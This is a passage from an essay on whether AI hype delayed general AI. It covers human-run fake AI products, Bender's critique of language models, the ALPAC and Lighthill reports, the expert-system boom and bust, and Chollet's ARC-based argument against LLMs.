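Some imitations use hidden workers instead of scripts. Nate, a start-up founded in 2018, offered a "universal shopping cart", an app that supposedly used AI to fill in the forms at any online shop so that users could buy with one tap. It raised more than $40 million. In April 2025 US prosecutors charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with fraud. They alleged that call-centre workers in the Philippines had completed the purchases by hand and that the automation rate was "effectively zero" (Inside Retail's *Nate CEO charged with fraud, used human workers instead of AI*). Saniger pleaded not guilty that December, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025).

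If the allegations are true, Nate's customers could not tell the difference and had little reason to care, since their parcels arrived. The investors did care, because software can serve a million more shoppers at little extra cost, while a call centre's costs grow with the number of customers. Prosecutors also say that Nate had bought some AI technology and hired data scientists, so it seems to have used people because the automation did not work. A commentary published by UNU-MERIT (2019), a research institute in Maastricht, similarly treated "pseudo-AI" with human operators as a sign of how hard most firms found it to adopt real AI. If that is right, the imitations were more a result of slow progress than a cause of it.

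Amazon's checkout-free shops are harder to classify. Their Just Walk Out system uses cameras and shelf sensors to work out what shoppers take and charges them after they leave. The Information reported that in 2022 about 700 of every 1,000 sales needed human review, and that more than 1,000 people in India did this work. Bender lists the system among supposedly automatic services that workers monitor or run themselves.

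Amazon called that account inaccurate. It said the workers mainly labelled shopping footage to train the system, and checked only a small minority of visits, when the software was unsure. The accounts differ partly over the purpose of the labelling, and the same label can both correct a receipt and improve the software. But the 70% figure conflicts with Amazon's "small minority", and Amazon did not publish figures that would settle the disagreement. In April 2024 it began replacing the system in its larger Fresh supermarkets with trolleys that scan items, but it continued to sell the system to other businesses.

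One useful test of automation is whether the product would keep working if its human workers all went home. Nate, as prosecutors describe it, would have stopped taking orders within the hour. Amazon's shops would have kept working, but receipts would have had more mistakes or taken longer to arrive. A chatbot would carry on as before, although its makers also depend heavily on human labour. Bender cites Mercor, which hires doctors, lawyers and other specialists to produce and grade training material and had reached a $10 billion valuation by late 2025. Those specialists deserve credit and decent pay, but they are not involved when the model answers a question.

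### Did imitations hold back the real thing?

Voice assistants met the demand for hands-free timers but left the demand for conversation largely unmet, as anyone who owned one could tell. When LLMs made better conversation possible, Amazon and Apple both replaced products that hundreds of millions of people were already using. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a passable imitation removes the reason to build something better. But the two companies moved slowly, and both relied partly on models from elsewhere. Bloomberg reported in late 2025 that Apple was planning to pay Google about $1 billion a year to use one of its models. For a company of Apple's size, that is close to the case in the last row of the table above, where renting makes the script pointless.

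It is less clear whether assistants took money from research. Amazon lost more than $6 billion on devices in 2019, the year Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. The losses came from cheap speakers, a large staff and projects such as the home robot, which cost more than $1 billion to develop. The money could have paid for a lot of work on language models, but nothing suggests that Amazon would have spent it that way without Alexa, and it might have gone into warehouses instead.

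Some of the money did pay for research. Voice assistants gave companies a commercial reason to improve speech recognition, and Amazon published much of its speech research. In 2016 Amazon began sponsoring university teams to build a program that could chat coherently for 20 minutes. The first winners, from the University of Washington, averaged about ten minutes. Google was selling a scripted assistant in 2017 when it published the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, so the assistant evidently did not stop its researchers from working on something better.

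Nate's $40 million was too small to matter to the field. Bender cites a figure of about $151 billion for private investment in AI worldwide in 2024, nearly 4,000 times as much. A fraud of Nate's size can ruin its investors without affecting when AGI arrives, unless it frightens other investors away.

The substitution argument therefore applies better to some companies than to the field as a whole. It may help explain why Siri and Alexa improved so little in their first decade. To show that imitations delayed AGI, someone would have to identify research that stopped because of them and that nobody else took up. The history of voice assistants contains no clear example.

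### Are language models imitations too?

A stronger version of the argument is that the replacements are imitations too. Bender accepts that LLMs are far more complex than ELIZA, since their makers train them on enormous amounts of text instead of writing rules, but argues that they still only manipulate the form of language, the words and their order, without access to their meaning.

The argument draws on research into how people understand each other. Listeners use what they know about the speaker and the situation, as well as the words, to work out what the speaker meant, and this requires imagining a mind behind the words. People do this automatically, so they also do it with a chatbot's text, but on Bender's account the mind they imagine isn't there. A company can then use the chatbot's fluency to make other products labelled "AI" seem more capable.

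Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the limits of learning language from form alone with a story in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two people stranded on separate islands send messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which words tend to follow which, and starts to answer in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other islander asks how to fight off a bear with a couple of sticks, it cannot work out useful advice because it has never encountered a bear or a stick. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea for help, and its answers were useless.

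Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears, which Bender could attribute to the many pages about bears in their training text. A similar dispute concerns a pair of sentences from Winograd, which other researchers later developed into a test. The police refused some protesters a permit either "because they feared violence" or "because they advocated violence". Readers know "they" means the police in the first sentence and the protesters in the second. Bender says that resolving such references in general requires understanding, though surface patterns can approximate it. In 2020 GPT-3 got about 88% of a standard set of such sentences right, which could mean either that it had some understanding or that the test required less of it than people had assumed.

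The main reply to Bender is that AGI, defined as AI that can do most of the intellectual work a person can do, doesn't depend on how the system does that work. ELIZA only appeared to offer therapy, but a proof that the Lean proof checker accepts is a proof whatever produced it. A system that reliably did an accountant's job would count towards AGI on this definition even if it understood nothing about money.

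In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block objected to judging minds by performance alone. He imagined a machine that stored a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length, so that it would talk like an intelligent person while only looking up answers. His point holds in principle, but no such machine could exist. If a person could make any of 1,000 remarks at each of 20 turns, the machine would need to cover 10⁶⁰ conversations, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. A real system that keeps succeeding at new tasks must be doing something other than looking up complete answers. The new mathematical proofs of 2026 are good evidence of this.

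Bender's argument still largely holds as a warning about evidence. The ELIZA effect leads people to overrate fluent conversation, so a pleasant chat with a model is weak evidence that it can do a job. Knowing how a system works also helps predict where it will fail. A person who can explain a tax rule can usually apply it to an unusual case, but a model that explains the rule equally well may not be able to. A performance-based definition accounts for this difference only if someone tests the model on unusual cases.

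The disagreement also affects what it would mean for hype to delay AGI. If AGI is judged by performance, an LLM that does more of people's work each year is a step towards it, however little the LLM resembles a mind. If AGI requires the kind of understanding Bender has in mind, LLMs could take over most office work without bringing AGI any closer, and they would delay it only by drawing money and people away from research that might lead to it.

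## Broken promises and the loss of research funding

Imitation systems could delay AGI only by displacing better research. Broken promises threaten research more directly, because funders who feel misled may stop paying for it. In this argument, researchers or companies promise too much, funders pay, and the results fall short. The funders then lose trust in the whole field and cut sound work along with the failures. Funding cuts would delay AGI only if they hit sound work, since ending only hopeless projects would save money without slowing progress.

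### The translating machine of 1954

On January 7, 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, a computer with a vocabulary of 250 words translated Russian sentences into English. Plumb (1954), in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, wrote in The New York Times that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the computer could store. IBM expected to have a computer designed for translation within three to five years. Léon Dostert, the Georgetown University linguist behind the project, forecast that in "five, perhaps three, years" machines might well be translating several languages in important fields.

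*The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) explains that the program's dictionary stored word stems and endings separately. Each entry had one or two English translations and some code numbers, which determined which of six rules the program applied. For example, the Russian words for "angle" and "coal" can share the stem "ugl-". A code on the stem made the program check the ending and print "angle" for "-a" or "coal" for "-ya". Another rule swapped neighbouring words, so that the Russian "general major" became "major general".

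These rules were enough for the sixty or so sentences in the demonstration but could not have handled much more. They took account only of neighbouring words, and the sentences contained no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses. About twenty sentences dealt with subjects other than chemistry, and these impressed the journalists most. The linguists had written dictionary entries and codes specifically for them. Members of the team denied deceiving anyone, and Hutchins thinks this was basically true of the chemistry sentences.

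Dostert wanted the demonstration to attract money for research, and eventually it did. The first grant came from the Central Intelligence Agency in June 1956, apparently because the Soviet Union had also become interested in machine translation. A new team of more than twenty people examined the 1954 method for a few months and then abandoned it. A few months' work would therefore have been enough to show that Dostert's forecast went far beyond the evidence.

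### The ALPAC report

In October 1963 the government agencies funding machine translation research asked for an expert review. The review committee, ALPAC, reported in *Language and Machines* (1966) that no computer could produce useful translations of general scientific text without human help, and that none was likely to do so soon. Readers of unedited machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. One system translated the Russian term for guinea pigs as "the maritime piglets". Human editors could correct such mistakes, but edited machine translation cost the US Air Force $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $33 for an outside translator. There was no shortage of translators either, since about 500 had registered for work in Washington and no government post was vacant.

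The ALPAC committee put the government's spending at about $20 million over ten years. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, estimates that American research on machine translation received closer to $12 million or $13 million, because the $20 million also covered computer equipment, other research and the committee's own costs.

Hutchins objects more seriously to how ALPAC used the 1954 demonstration. After some recent translations, the committee printed a dozen sentences of the kind shown in 1954 and pointed out that the older ones read better. But Dostert's team had built its program around a small set of sentences, whereas the later systems had to translate an article on space biology that nobody had prepared for them. The demonstration had already raised expectations too high, and the comparison made twelve years of real work look like a decline.

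ALPAC still recommended that the government support computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science in its own right. A letter at the front of the report expresses fear that funders would cut this work as well, and suggests spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on it. However, Hutchins concludes that the report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years and made interest in the subject almost shameful. Soon after the report appeared, Nelson (1967) found that only a small number of American institutions still had machine translation projects.

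Even so, ALPAC did not cause all the funding losses, and the losses may not have delayed good machine translation by much. Georgetown's project had received no money since 1963, while a group at the University of Texas carried on until 1975. The statistical methods that IBM applied successfully to translation in the late 1980s needed large collections of text and a lot of computer time. Few researchers had either in 1966, so another decade of funding for hand-written rules might have achieved little.

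### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council had helped pay for a large AI department at the University of Edinburgh. By the early 1970s, the council was concerned that British AI research was not delivering the promised results, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). It asked James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician who had never worked on AI, to review the field.

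The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) divides AI into three categories. Category A is advanced automation, such as reading printed characters. Category C is the use of computers to model the brain and nervous system. Category B, mainly building robots, is supposed to connect the other two. Lighthill thought automation and brain modelling had made respectable progress, though less than people had hoped. He found the work on robots so discouraging that he doubted whether AI was a single field.

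Lighthill's main technical explanation was the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of possible sequences that had also defeated the General Problem Solver. He also used researchers' promises against them. In 1972 respected scientists had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s. He suggested comparing such predictions with the results of earlier ones.

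According to an introduction to the online edition, the report caused a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders, which lasted almost a decade. But the council may have already wanted to cut funding and used unkept promises partly as a convenient argument. Thomas Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the council gave the supposedly independent review early direction. The Edinburgh researchers had also fallen out so badly that the university considered moving one group to a new department.

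It is also hard to say how much sound work Britain lost. In 1982 Lighthill wrote that the reorganisation after his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish", though he had an obvious interest in thinking so. But a review that year by the computer scientist Roger Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which suggests it was short of both.

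### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

Many histories treat the Lighthill report as the start of a first AI winter that spread to the United States. Haigh disputes this in Communications of the ACM. Membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), rose from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in mid-1978, an average of 23% a year during what were supposedly the worst years. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, so AI was attracting a growing share of computer scientists. The term "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in English-language books.

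Haigh accepts that some leading laboratories may have suffered. In 1973 Congress barred the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, from funding work without a direct military purpose, and the agency became DARPA. Congress was worried about military influence over universities during the Vietnam War, so disappointment with AI does not explain the new law. Only a few universities had received the agency's large, loosely supervised AI grants, but their researchers gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs that shaped later histories.

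Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, accepts that there was a first AI winter and dates it from the mid-1970s to 1980. In this account, early programs relied on logic, which could not represent the richness of real problems or handle them at full size, and interest recovered only when researchers turned to expert knowledge. This describes the technical disappointment fairly, but Senator gives no figures for funding or jobs in those years.

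Haigh's figures are better evidence, though they don't measure funding either. Computer scientists could join SIGART out of curiosity, so membership could triple even while grants to the best laboratories shrank. But such rapid growth is hard to reconcile with a general collapse. The 1970s seem to have brought cuts in a few places, some of them painful, while the field as a whole expanded. AI research continued even at Edinburgh, where Geoffrey Hinton, who later led the revival of neural networks, trained during that decade.

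### How an expert system worked

The winter that followed the 1980s boom in expert systems is much less disputed. An expert system was a program designed to reproduce a specialist's decisions from a list of if-then rules. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University, who did most to promote them, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional.

The rules were separate from the "inference engine", the part of the program that applied them. The most famous system, XCON, worked out which parts the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) needed to build each computer a customer ordered. A simplified version might have three rules:

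- If the order includes a disk drive but no controller for it, add a controller.
- If the parts need more power than the order provides, add a power supply.
- If the parts do not fit in the cabinet, add a cabinet.

When a customer orders a disk drive, the first rule adds a controller. The controller needs power, so the second rule may add an extra power supply. If that doesn't fit, the third rule applies. The engine stops when no rule applies. Other systems worked backwards. Mycin, which diagnosed blood infections, started with a possible conclusion and looked for the evidence its rules required.

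Specialists called knowledge engineers interviewed an expert, drafted rules and tried them on test cases. When the system made a mistake, they traced the chain of rules behind it and asked the expert what to change. Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that the first version of XCON had 480 rules. DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

This process never really ended, because whenever DEC brought out a new part, somebody had to write new rules and check whether they interfered with the old ones. The original 480 rules form about 115,000 pairs, and doubling the number of rules roughly quadruples the number of pairs. In most pairs the rules don't affect each other, but the maintainers had to find the pairs in which they did. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems.

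DEC could afford these 59 people. If each cost $100,000 a year, the total would be $5.9 million, far less than the savings the company claimed. But if a company saved $2 million a year with an expert system, those savings would not have covered even half as many people. Companies had bought the software to replace scarce experts, but they needed AI specialists to maintain it, and a shortage of those specialists had pushed up their wages.

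Senator notes that expert systems also became unreliable at the edges of their knowledge, had no common sense and could not learn. They often automated only a small part of a job. A program that diagnosed illnesses well still saved doctors little time, because doctors spend most of their day on other things. Doug Lenat's Cyc project tried to supply common sense by writing down everyday knowledge as rules, which Lenat estimated would take about 2,000 years of human labour. Cyc now has some 30 million rules but has not become the general reasoner he hoped for.

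### Japan, Congress and the boom

In 1982 the Japanese government started the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build computers that could reason and use ordinary language. Feigenbaum warned that only massive public investment in expert systems could stop Japan from overtaking the United States in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles. He wanted "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". The fear was reasonable, because Japanese companies were already doing very well in memory chips. But Feigenbaum had helped to invent the expert systems he wanted the government to fund, and he also co-founded three companies.

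The campaign worked, and in 1983 DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, promising Congress direct military uses, including a self-driving vehicle. The agency assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once computers became faster. There was little evidence for this. XCON had succeeded in one narrow task for which human experts could supply the rules, but a vehicle on open ground meets situations that nobody has written rules for.

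Private money followed, and Senator puts commercial investment in expert systems at about $1 billion in 1985. Large companies set up AI groups, and start-ups sold workstations designed to run Lisp, the main AI programming language, and software for building expert systems. One founder recalled that new expert-system companies seemed to appear every week.

### A forecast of winter

In 1984, near the height of the boom, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel on whether expectations were too high, transcribed in *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). Drew McDermott of Yale University described a worst case for the next five years, which some people were already calling an "AI Winter". He did not think this, or even a milder version, was very likely.

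| McDermott's worst case | What happened |
|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses because its vehicles fail | DARPA dropped its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and turned to high-performance computing, though its speech recognition work had gone well |
| The Fifth Generation fails and Japan abandons computing | The project ran until 1992 with little commercial success; Japan did not abandon computing |
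| Every start-up fails | Sales slumped and investors stopped funding new ones, but several companies lasted until the late 1990s or longer |
| Nobody can get money for AI | Grants became harder to get, though established professors mostly stayed in the field |
| Researchers rename their projects | Many did; companies later sold rule-based programs as "business logic" |

Haigh's claim that the winter came "just as described" is a little too strong. But the description was close enough to make the panel's disagreement about how disappointment would lead to cuts worth revisiting.

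Roger Schank, also of Yale, expected the damage to come through big business. Companies were filling their AI groups with people, many of whom had only read a book on the subject. When these groups disappointed, he predicted, company presidents would complain to senior officials at the Defense Department, who would cut research that had nothing to do with the failures. John McDermott, who had designed XCON (no relation to Drew McDermott), doubted this. He thought people who found AI less useful than they had hoped would become better informed and keep paying as long as a reasonable share of projects succeeded.

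An audience member then asked for successful expert systems other than XCON. John McDermott named several but could not say how much they were used or how much money they saved. His reasoning was sound, but it depended on what share of expert systems succeeded, which nobody at the meeting could measure. It may also explain the outcome, because a few failures would not have mattered if most companies had seen savings like DEC's, but most companies did not.

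Relational databases, which store information in linked tables, also began with bold ideas that experts disputed, and start-ups with close ties to universities also sold them. But they became standard in large companies and made Oracle rich. They succeeded despite high expectations because ordinary companies could use them.

Disappointment was one of several causes of the collapse. Cheaper general-purpose workstations overtook the specialised Lisp machines, which would probably have happened even if expert systems had worked perfectly. The Reagan administration's budget cuts reduced DARPA's efforts. AI publications and funding in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, so the slump was not worldwide.

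The cuts reached beyond expert systems. Haigh reports in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM) that the shortage of grants reduced opportunities for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Attendance at AI conferences fell sharply after 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. Grosz recalls in *Whither AI* (2005) that in 1993–95 researchers were still worried about an AI winter. The self-driving vehicle project that DARPA dropped had also paid for research at Carnegie Mellon University that later developers built on, so a failed flagship project could still contain sound work.

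### What grew during the winter

A bust could have done some good if the boom had favoured the wrong methods. Haigh argues that AI became more pluralistic once people lost faith in hand-written rules. Two general conferences dominated the field in the 1980s, but by the early 2010s researchers were spread over about a dozen conferences on subjects such as robots, computer vision and neural networks.

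Statistical methods gained most at first. Expert systems mostly treated statements as true or false, or attached confidence estimates calculated by arbitrary rules. Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, developed networks that connected beliefs by probabilities and updated them as new evidence arrived. At IBM, Fred Jelinek's group taught computers to recognise speech by estimating how likely each word was to follow another. The group needed a huge amount of text, and found much of it in 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself against an antitrust case. By about 1992, language researchers generally preferred statistical methods to hand-written grammar rules.

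Neural networks also returned. They consist of layers of simple units joined by adjustable connections, and they learn from examples instead of following rules written by people. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how to adjust the connections in networks with several layers. Ten years later, commercial machines were using neural networks to read the numbers on cheques. In 2012 a network built by Hinton and two students easily won a leading image-recognition competition, and today's language models are neural networks too.

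Haigh's account shows that these methods spread during the winter, but not that the winter caused them to spread. All of them had started earlier. Jelinek's group began in the 1970s, Pearl was working on his networks by the mid-1980s, and the 1986 paper appeared at the peak of the boom. The bust may only have given existing ideas a better chance of reaching students, textbooks and conferences. But neural networks remained marginal until the 2010s, and more research money in the 1990s might have helped them too.

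Lack of computing power was probably a bigger obstacle than lack of trust. In 1984 IBM's system could reliably recognise words from a vocabulary of 5,000, but it needed a mainframe running overnight to process each sentence. The winning network of 2012 ran on graphics chips that nobody could have bought in the 1980s.

### How booms end

Senator describes three ways a boom can end. In "disillusionment", expectations collapse and funders withdraw, as they did with expert systems. In "realism", people gradually learn what the technology is good for, and the boom deflates without a crash. In "explosion", the technology meets or exceeds expectations and changes the world, as the internet did despite the crash in internet companies' shares.

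Senator compares expert systems with large language models, which have also come to dominate AI research. Both store human knowledge, but engineers wrote an expert system's rules by hand, while a language model learns from text that nobody has fully checked. Senator's figure for 1985 is about $1 billion, while corporate investment in AI in 2024 was more than $252 billion. That is still more than 80 times as much after inflation, although the two estimates cover different things. Manufacturers built Lisp machines in small numbers and sold them mainly to research laboratories, whereas Nvidia and other very rich companies supply today's AI hardware.

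Senator hopes for realism and considers it far more likely than the extremes, but does not rule out an explosion. The paper relies on evidence from 2025, including a report that 95% of companies' generative AI trials were failing. Since then, AI has proved major theorems and learned to complete long software tasks. These achievements make it much harder to repeat the 1980s objection that the technology works only in a few narrow cases, but they do not settle the separate question of whether investors will get their money back.

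### A sum for boom and bust

Whether a boom and a bust delay AGI depends on how much useful research the boom adds and the bust removes. Suppose AGI needs 30 units of research and, without hype, researchers complete one unit a year, so AGI arrives after 30 years. Now suppose a boom adds one unit a year for four years, and a bust then removes 0.6 units a year for six years.

The bust removes 3.6 units. If all the boom's extra work is useful, the boom adds 4 units, so researchers end up 0.4 units ahead and AGI arrives 0.4 years sooner. If half the extra work is wasted, the boom adds only 2 units, and AGI arrives 1.6 years later. With these numbers, hype speeds up AGI only if more than 90% of the extra work is useful. Other assumptions give quite different results.

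| Assumption | When AGI arrives |
|---|---|
| All the boom's extra work is useful | 0.4 years sooner |
| Half of it is useful | 1.6 years later |
| Half is useful, and the boom deflates without a bust | 2 years sooner |
| Half is useful, but funders cut the weakest projects first, so the bust removes only 0.3 units a year | 0.2 years sooner |
| Half is useful, but the bust opens the way to better methods, and later work goes 10% faster | 0.4 years sooner |
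| All of it is useful, but the bust lasts 13 years | 3.8 years later |

Replacing these invented numbers with real ones would first require yearly figures for what governments and companies spent on AI research, and an estimate of what they would have spent without the hype. The available spending figures are poor. ALPAC had access to the government's accounts, but its total for machine translation may still have been more than 50% too high. Senator's figure of $1 billion for 1985 is for commercial investment, much of which probably went on products and sales.

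Historians would also need to know how much of the boom's work helped later, and could trace which ideas in current systems came from projects that the boom paid for. Database software absorbed rule-based processing from expert systems, and AI research influenced modern programming languages, but an idea can be useful to a bank without bringing AGI closer. Schank's remarks in 1984 suggest that much of the extra money bought little research. An ARPA official had told him that the agency had more research money than researchers to spend it on, and high salaries were drawing scientists into product development.

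The length and depth of the bust are also uncertain. The 13 years in the last row run from the peak in conference attendance to its lowest point. But attendance is a poor measure of research, because it can miss people who continued the same work under another name, such as machine learning.

Even with better records, there would be only one bust that nearly everyone accepts, or two if Senator is right about the 1970s. The calculation also assumes that progress depends on the amount of research. If researchers in the 1990s were mainly waiting for faster chips and more data, the boom and the bust may each have changed the date of AGI by much less than the table suggests.

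## Concentration of research on one approach

A boom can also slow research while money is still coming in, if most of that money goes to an approach that turns out to be wrong. François Chollet made the best-known version of this argument in June 2024. Chollet, then at Google, created Keras, a widely used tool for building neural networks, and designed the original ARC-AGI puzzles. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he estimated that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "probably like 5-10 years".

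Chollet's reasons were that OpenAI had led the big companies to stop publishing their best research and had set off a burst of hype that drew new money and people to LLMs "instead of everything else they could be going to". He called LLMs an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI.

The two reasons, secrecy and crowding out, need separate evidence. Secrecy makes researchers rediscover what others already know, and it would do that even if LLMs were the right approach. Crowding out, in which other research loses money, people or attention, delays AGI only if that research could have contributed something LLMs lack. Only crowding out is directly about hype. Companies keep secrets because they have competitors, though hype makes the secrets worth more.

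Chollet added that progress had been faster in 2015 or 2016, when perhaps a thousandth as many people worked on AI, because researchers explored more directions. He offered no measurement of progress, and it is hard to think of one that would compare the two periods fairly.

### Curves and programs

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling every enclosed shape with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet meant every puzzle to be unfamiliar, so that memorised answers would not help. According to Freethink's *LLMs are a dead end to AGI, says François Chollet*, most people can solve 84% of the puzzles, while the best program in June 2024 solved 34%.

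Chollet explained the gap by describing a neural network as an enormous adjustable curve that training fits to many examples. Its answers are good near those examples and unreliable far from them. He contrasted this with program search, in which a computer tries combinations of small operations, such as "rotate" and "recolour", until one combination turns every example input into the right output. Program search can learn a rule from two or three examples. Its weakness is combinatorial explosion, which also defeated the General Problem Solver.

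Chollet wanted a hybrid in which program search would supply the overall structure and neural networks would guess which programs to try first. He said that making neural networks bigger would keep paying off commercially, but he considered that the easy part. He called the part that reasons "very hard and unobvious" and thought too few people were working on it.

The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that his more optimistic friends expected to add reasoning to LLMs within a couple of years by rewarding a model for chains of reasoning that ended in correct answers. Chollet called this "an empirical question". Three months later, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason in much the same way.

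### The ARC results

The scores on Chollet's tests are the best evidence on whether he was right about LLMs. He and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched the ARC Prize in 2024 partly to draw research away from LLMs. As scores rose, the organisers replaced the test twice.

| Test | An early result | A later result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 | 87.5% for OpenAI's o3, December 2024 |
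| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 24% for the best competition entry, November 2025 | 91.25% for the best competition entry, December 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Under 1% for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, spring 2026 | 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with its maker's adapter and 70.3% without, December 2026 |

The first row contains evidence for both sides. Between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4o in 2024, models grew hugely, but the score on ARC-AGI-1 rose only from 0% to about 5%. Chollet was right that size alone would not solve his puzzles. But in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Patel had asked him whether a score of 80% within a year would mean that LLMs were on track for AGI. Chollet doubted it would happen and said he would want to know how the model had done it. Six months later, o3 scored 87.5%. OpenAI had trained o3 on many of the public practice puzzles, and that run used 172 times as much computing as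 one that scored 75.7%, so Chollet had some grounds for asking how o3 had done it. Still, he wrote at the time that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model could.

Models improved on later tests too, and faster. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's best public models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in the spring of 2026. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra had used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. In the December scores given in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score without an adapter, 81.2%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon fell from 97.5% with an adapter to 49.8% without one, so the adapter still makes a large difference.

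The ARC-AGI-2 competition is a harder test of efficiency than the commercial scores, because entries run offline on modest hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a high-scoring 2026 entry that got 87.22% on the public leaderboard with four graphics chips and twelve hours of running time. It uses an LLM that anyone can download. Several copies of the model write and test programs that transform the grids, and a further step then inspects the results and revises them. For the ARC-AGI-3 games, the model tries a few moves at a time and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the guesses it has ruled out.

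This is recognisably the hybrid Chollet asked for, with neural networks proposing programs and a computer testing them. Astra similarly wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning moves. The main difference is that the LLM runs the search, whereas Chollet expected program search to be in charge and to use neural networks for suggestions. He therefore seems to have correctly identified what LLMs lacked in 2024 but overestimated how far researchers would have to move away from LLMs to supply it.

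There were early signs of this. Within a week of the interview, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, had GPT-4o write thousands of short programs for each puzzle and kept those that fit the puzzle's examples. This method scored about 50% on a public set of puzzles.

### Chollet's later views

Chollet changed his mind in stages. In an August 2024 keynote, summarised in *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, he still attributed LLMs' apparent progress in their weak areas to superficial, brittle fixes. After o3, he treated reasoning models as a real break from earlier models. In early 2025, he and Knoop founded a company, Ndea, to pursue program search guided by neural networks. In August 2025, he shortened his AGI forecast from about ten years to about five.

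Chollet's shorter forecast is hard to reconcile with his original claim that OpenAI delayed AGI by five to ten years. In August 2025 he expected AGI in about five years, around 2030. On that forecast, AGI would have arrived between 2020 and 2025 without the delay, and the early part of that range comes before ChatGPT and the hype that supposedly caused the delay. Chollet estimated the delay when he still expected AGI in about 2034, which would put the undelayed date between 2024 and 2029. But if reasoning models, which companies built out of LLMs, brought the date forward by years, his estimate of the delay should have shrunk as well.

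Chollet still does not think that scale is enough. According to the abstract of his talk in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025), large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". This is compatible with the gains in ARC scores, which came mostly from what developers did after pretraining. ARC Prize (2025) put reasoning systems on a par with the invention of LLMs, but maintained that AGI still needed new ideas.

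Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what counts as an LLM. LLMs did stall on Chollet's tests if the term covers only networks that have learned to predict text, but not if it also covers the systems that companies built on top of them with the money the hype attracted. The broader meaning is the relevant one because Chollet's complaint was about where the money went. TechRadar made the quotation a quote of the day in October 2026, after his views had changed (Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*).

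### LeCun and Sutton

Freethink quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as calling an LLM "an off-ramp, a distraction, a dead end" on the way to human-level intelligence. LeCun thinks a machine needs a model of how the physical world behaves so that it can predict the results of its actions, and he doubts that it can learn one from text alone. In 2024 he advised students who wanted to build the next generation of AI not to work on LLMs. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and started a company to develop these world models. The company raised about $1 billion in early 2026.

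Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the study of machines that learn by trial and error, raised a different objection in a September 2025 interview with Patel. He argued that an LLM learns what a person would say, whereas an animal learns what will happen. An LLM also doesn't learn from its work after training ends. Sutton expects systems that learn continually from their own experience to overtake LLMs. He doubted that researchers would simply add continual learning to LLMs, because he thinks people who start from human knowledge tend to get locked into that approach.

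Sutton's objection has held up better than LeCun's remark, though the trend of 2026 complicates it. The reasoning models learned partly by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, which is reinforcement learning applied to an LLM. But Sutton had in mind an agent that keeps learning for as long as it runs, which is still different from a model that keeps notes in a file. Frieder's entry learned on the test games only through such notes, without changing the network.

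### What secrecy costs

On the podcast, Knoop pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4 paper and Google's Gemini paper gave no technical detail about important parts of the work. OpenAI left GPT-4's size, training data and training method out of its 2023 report, citing competition and safety. Google published the transformer design openly in 2017, but by April 2025 Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, according to the Financial Times.

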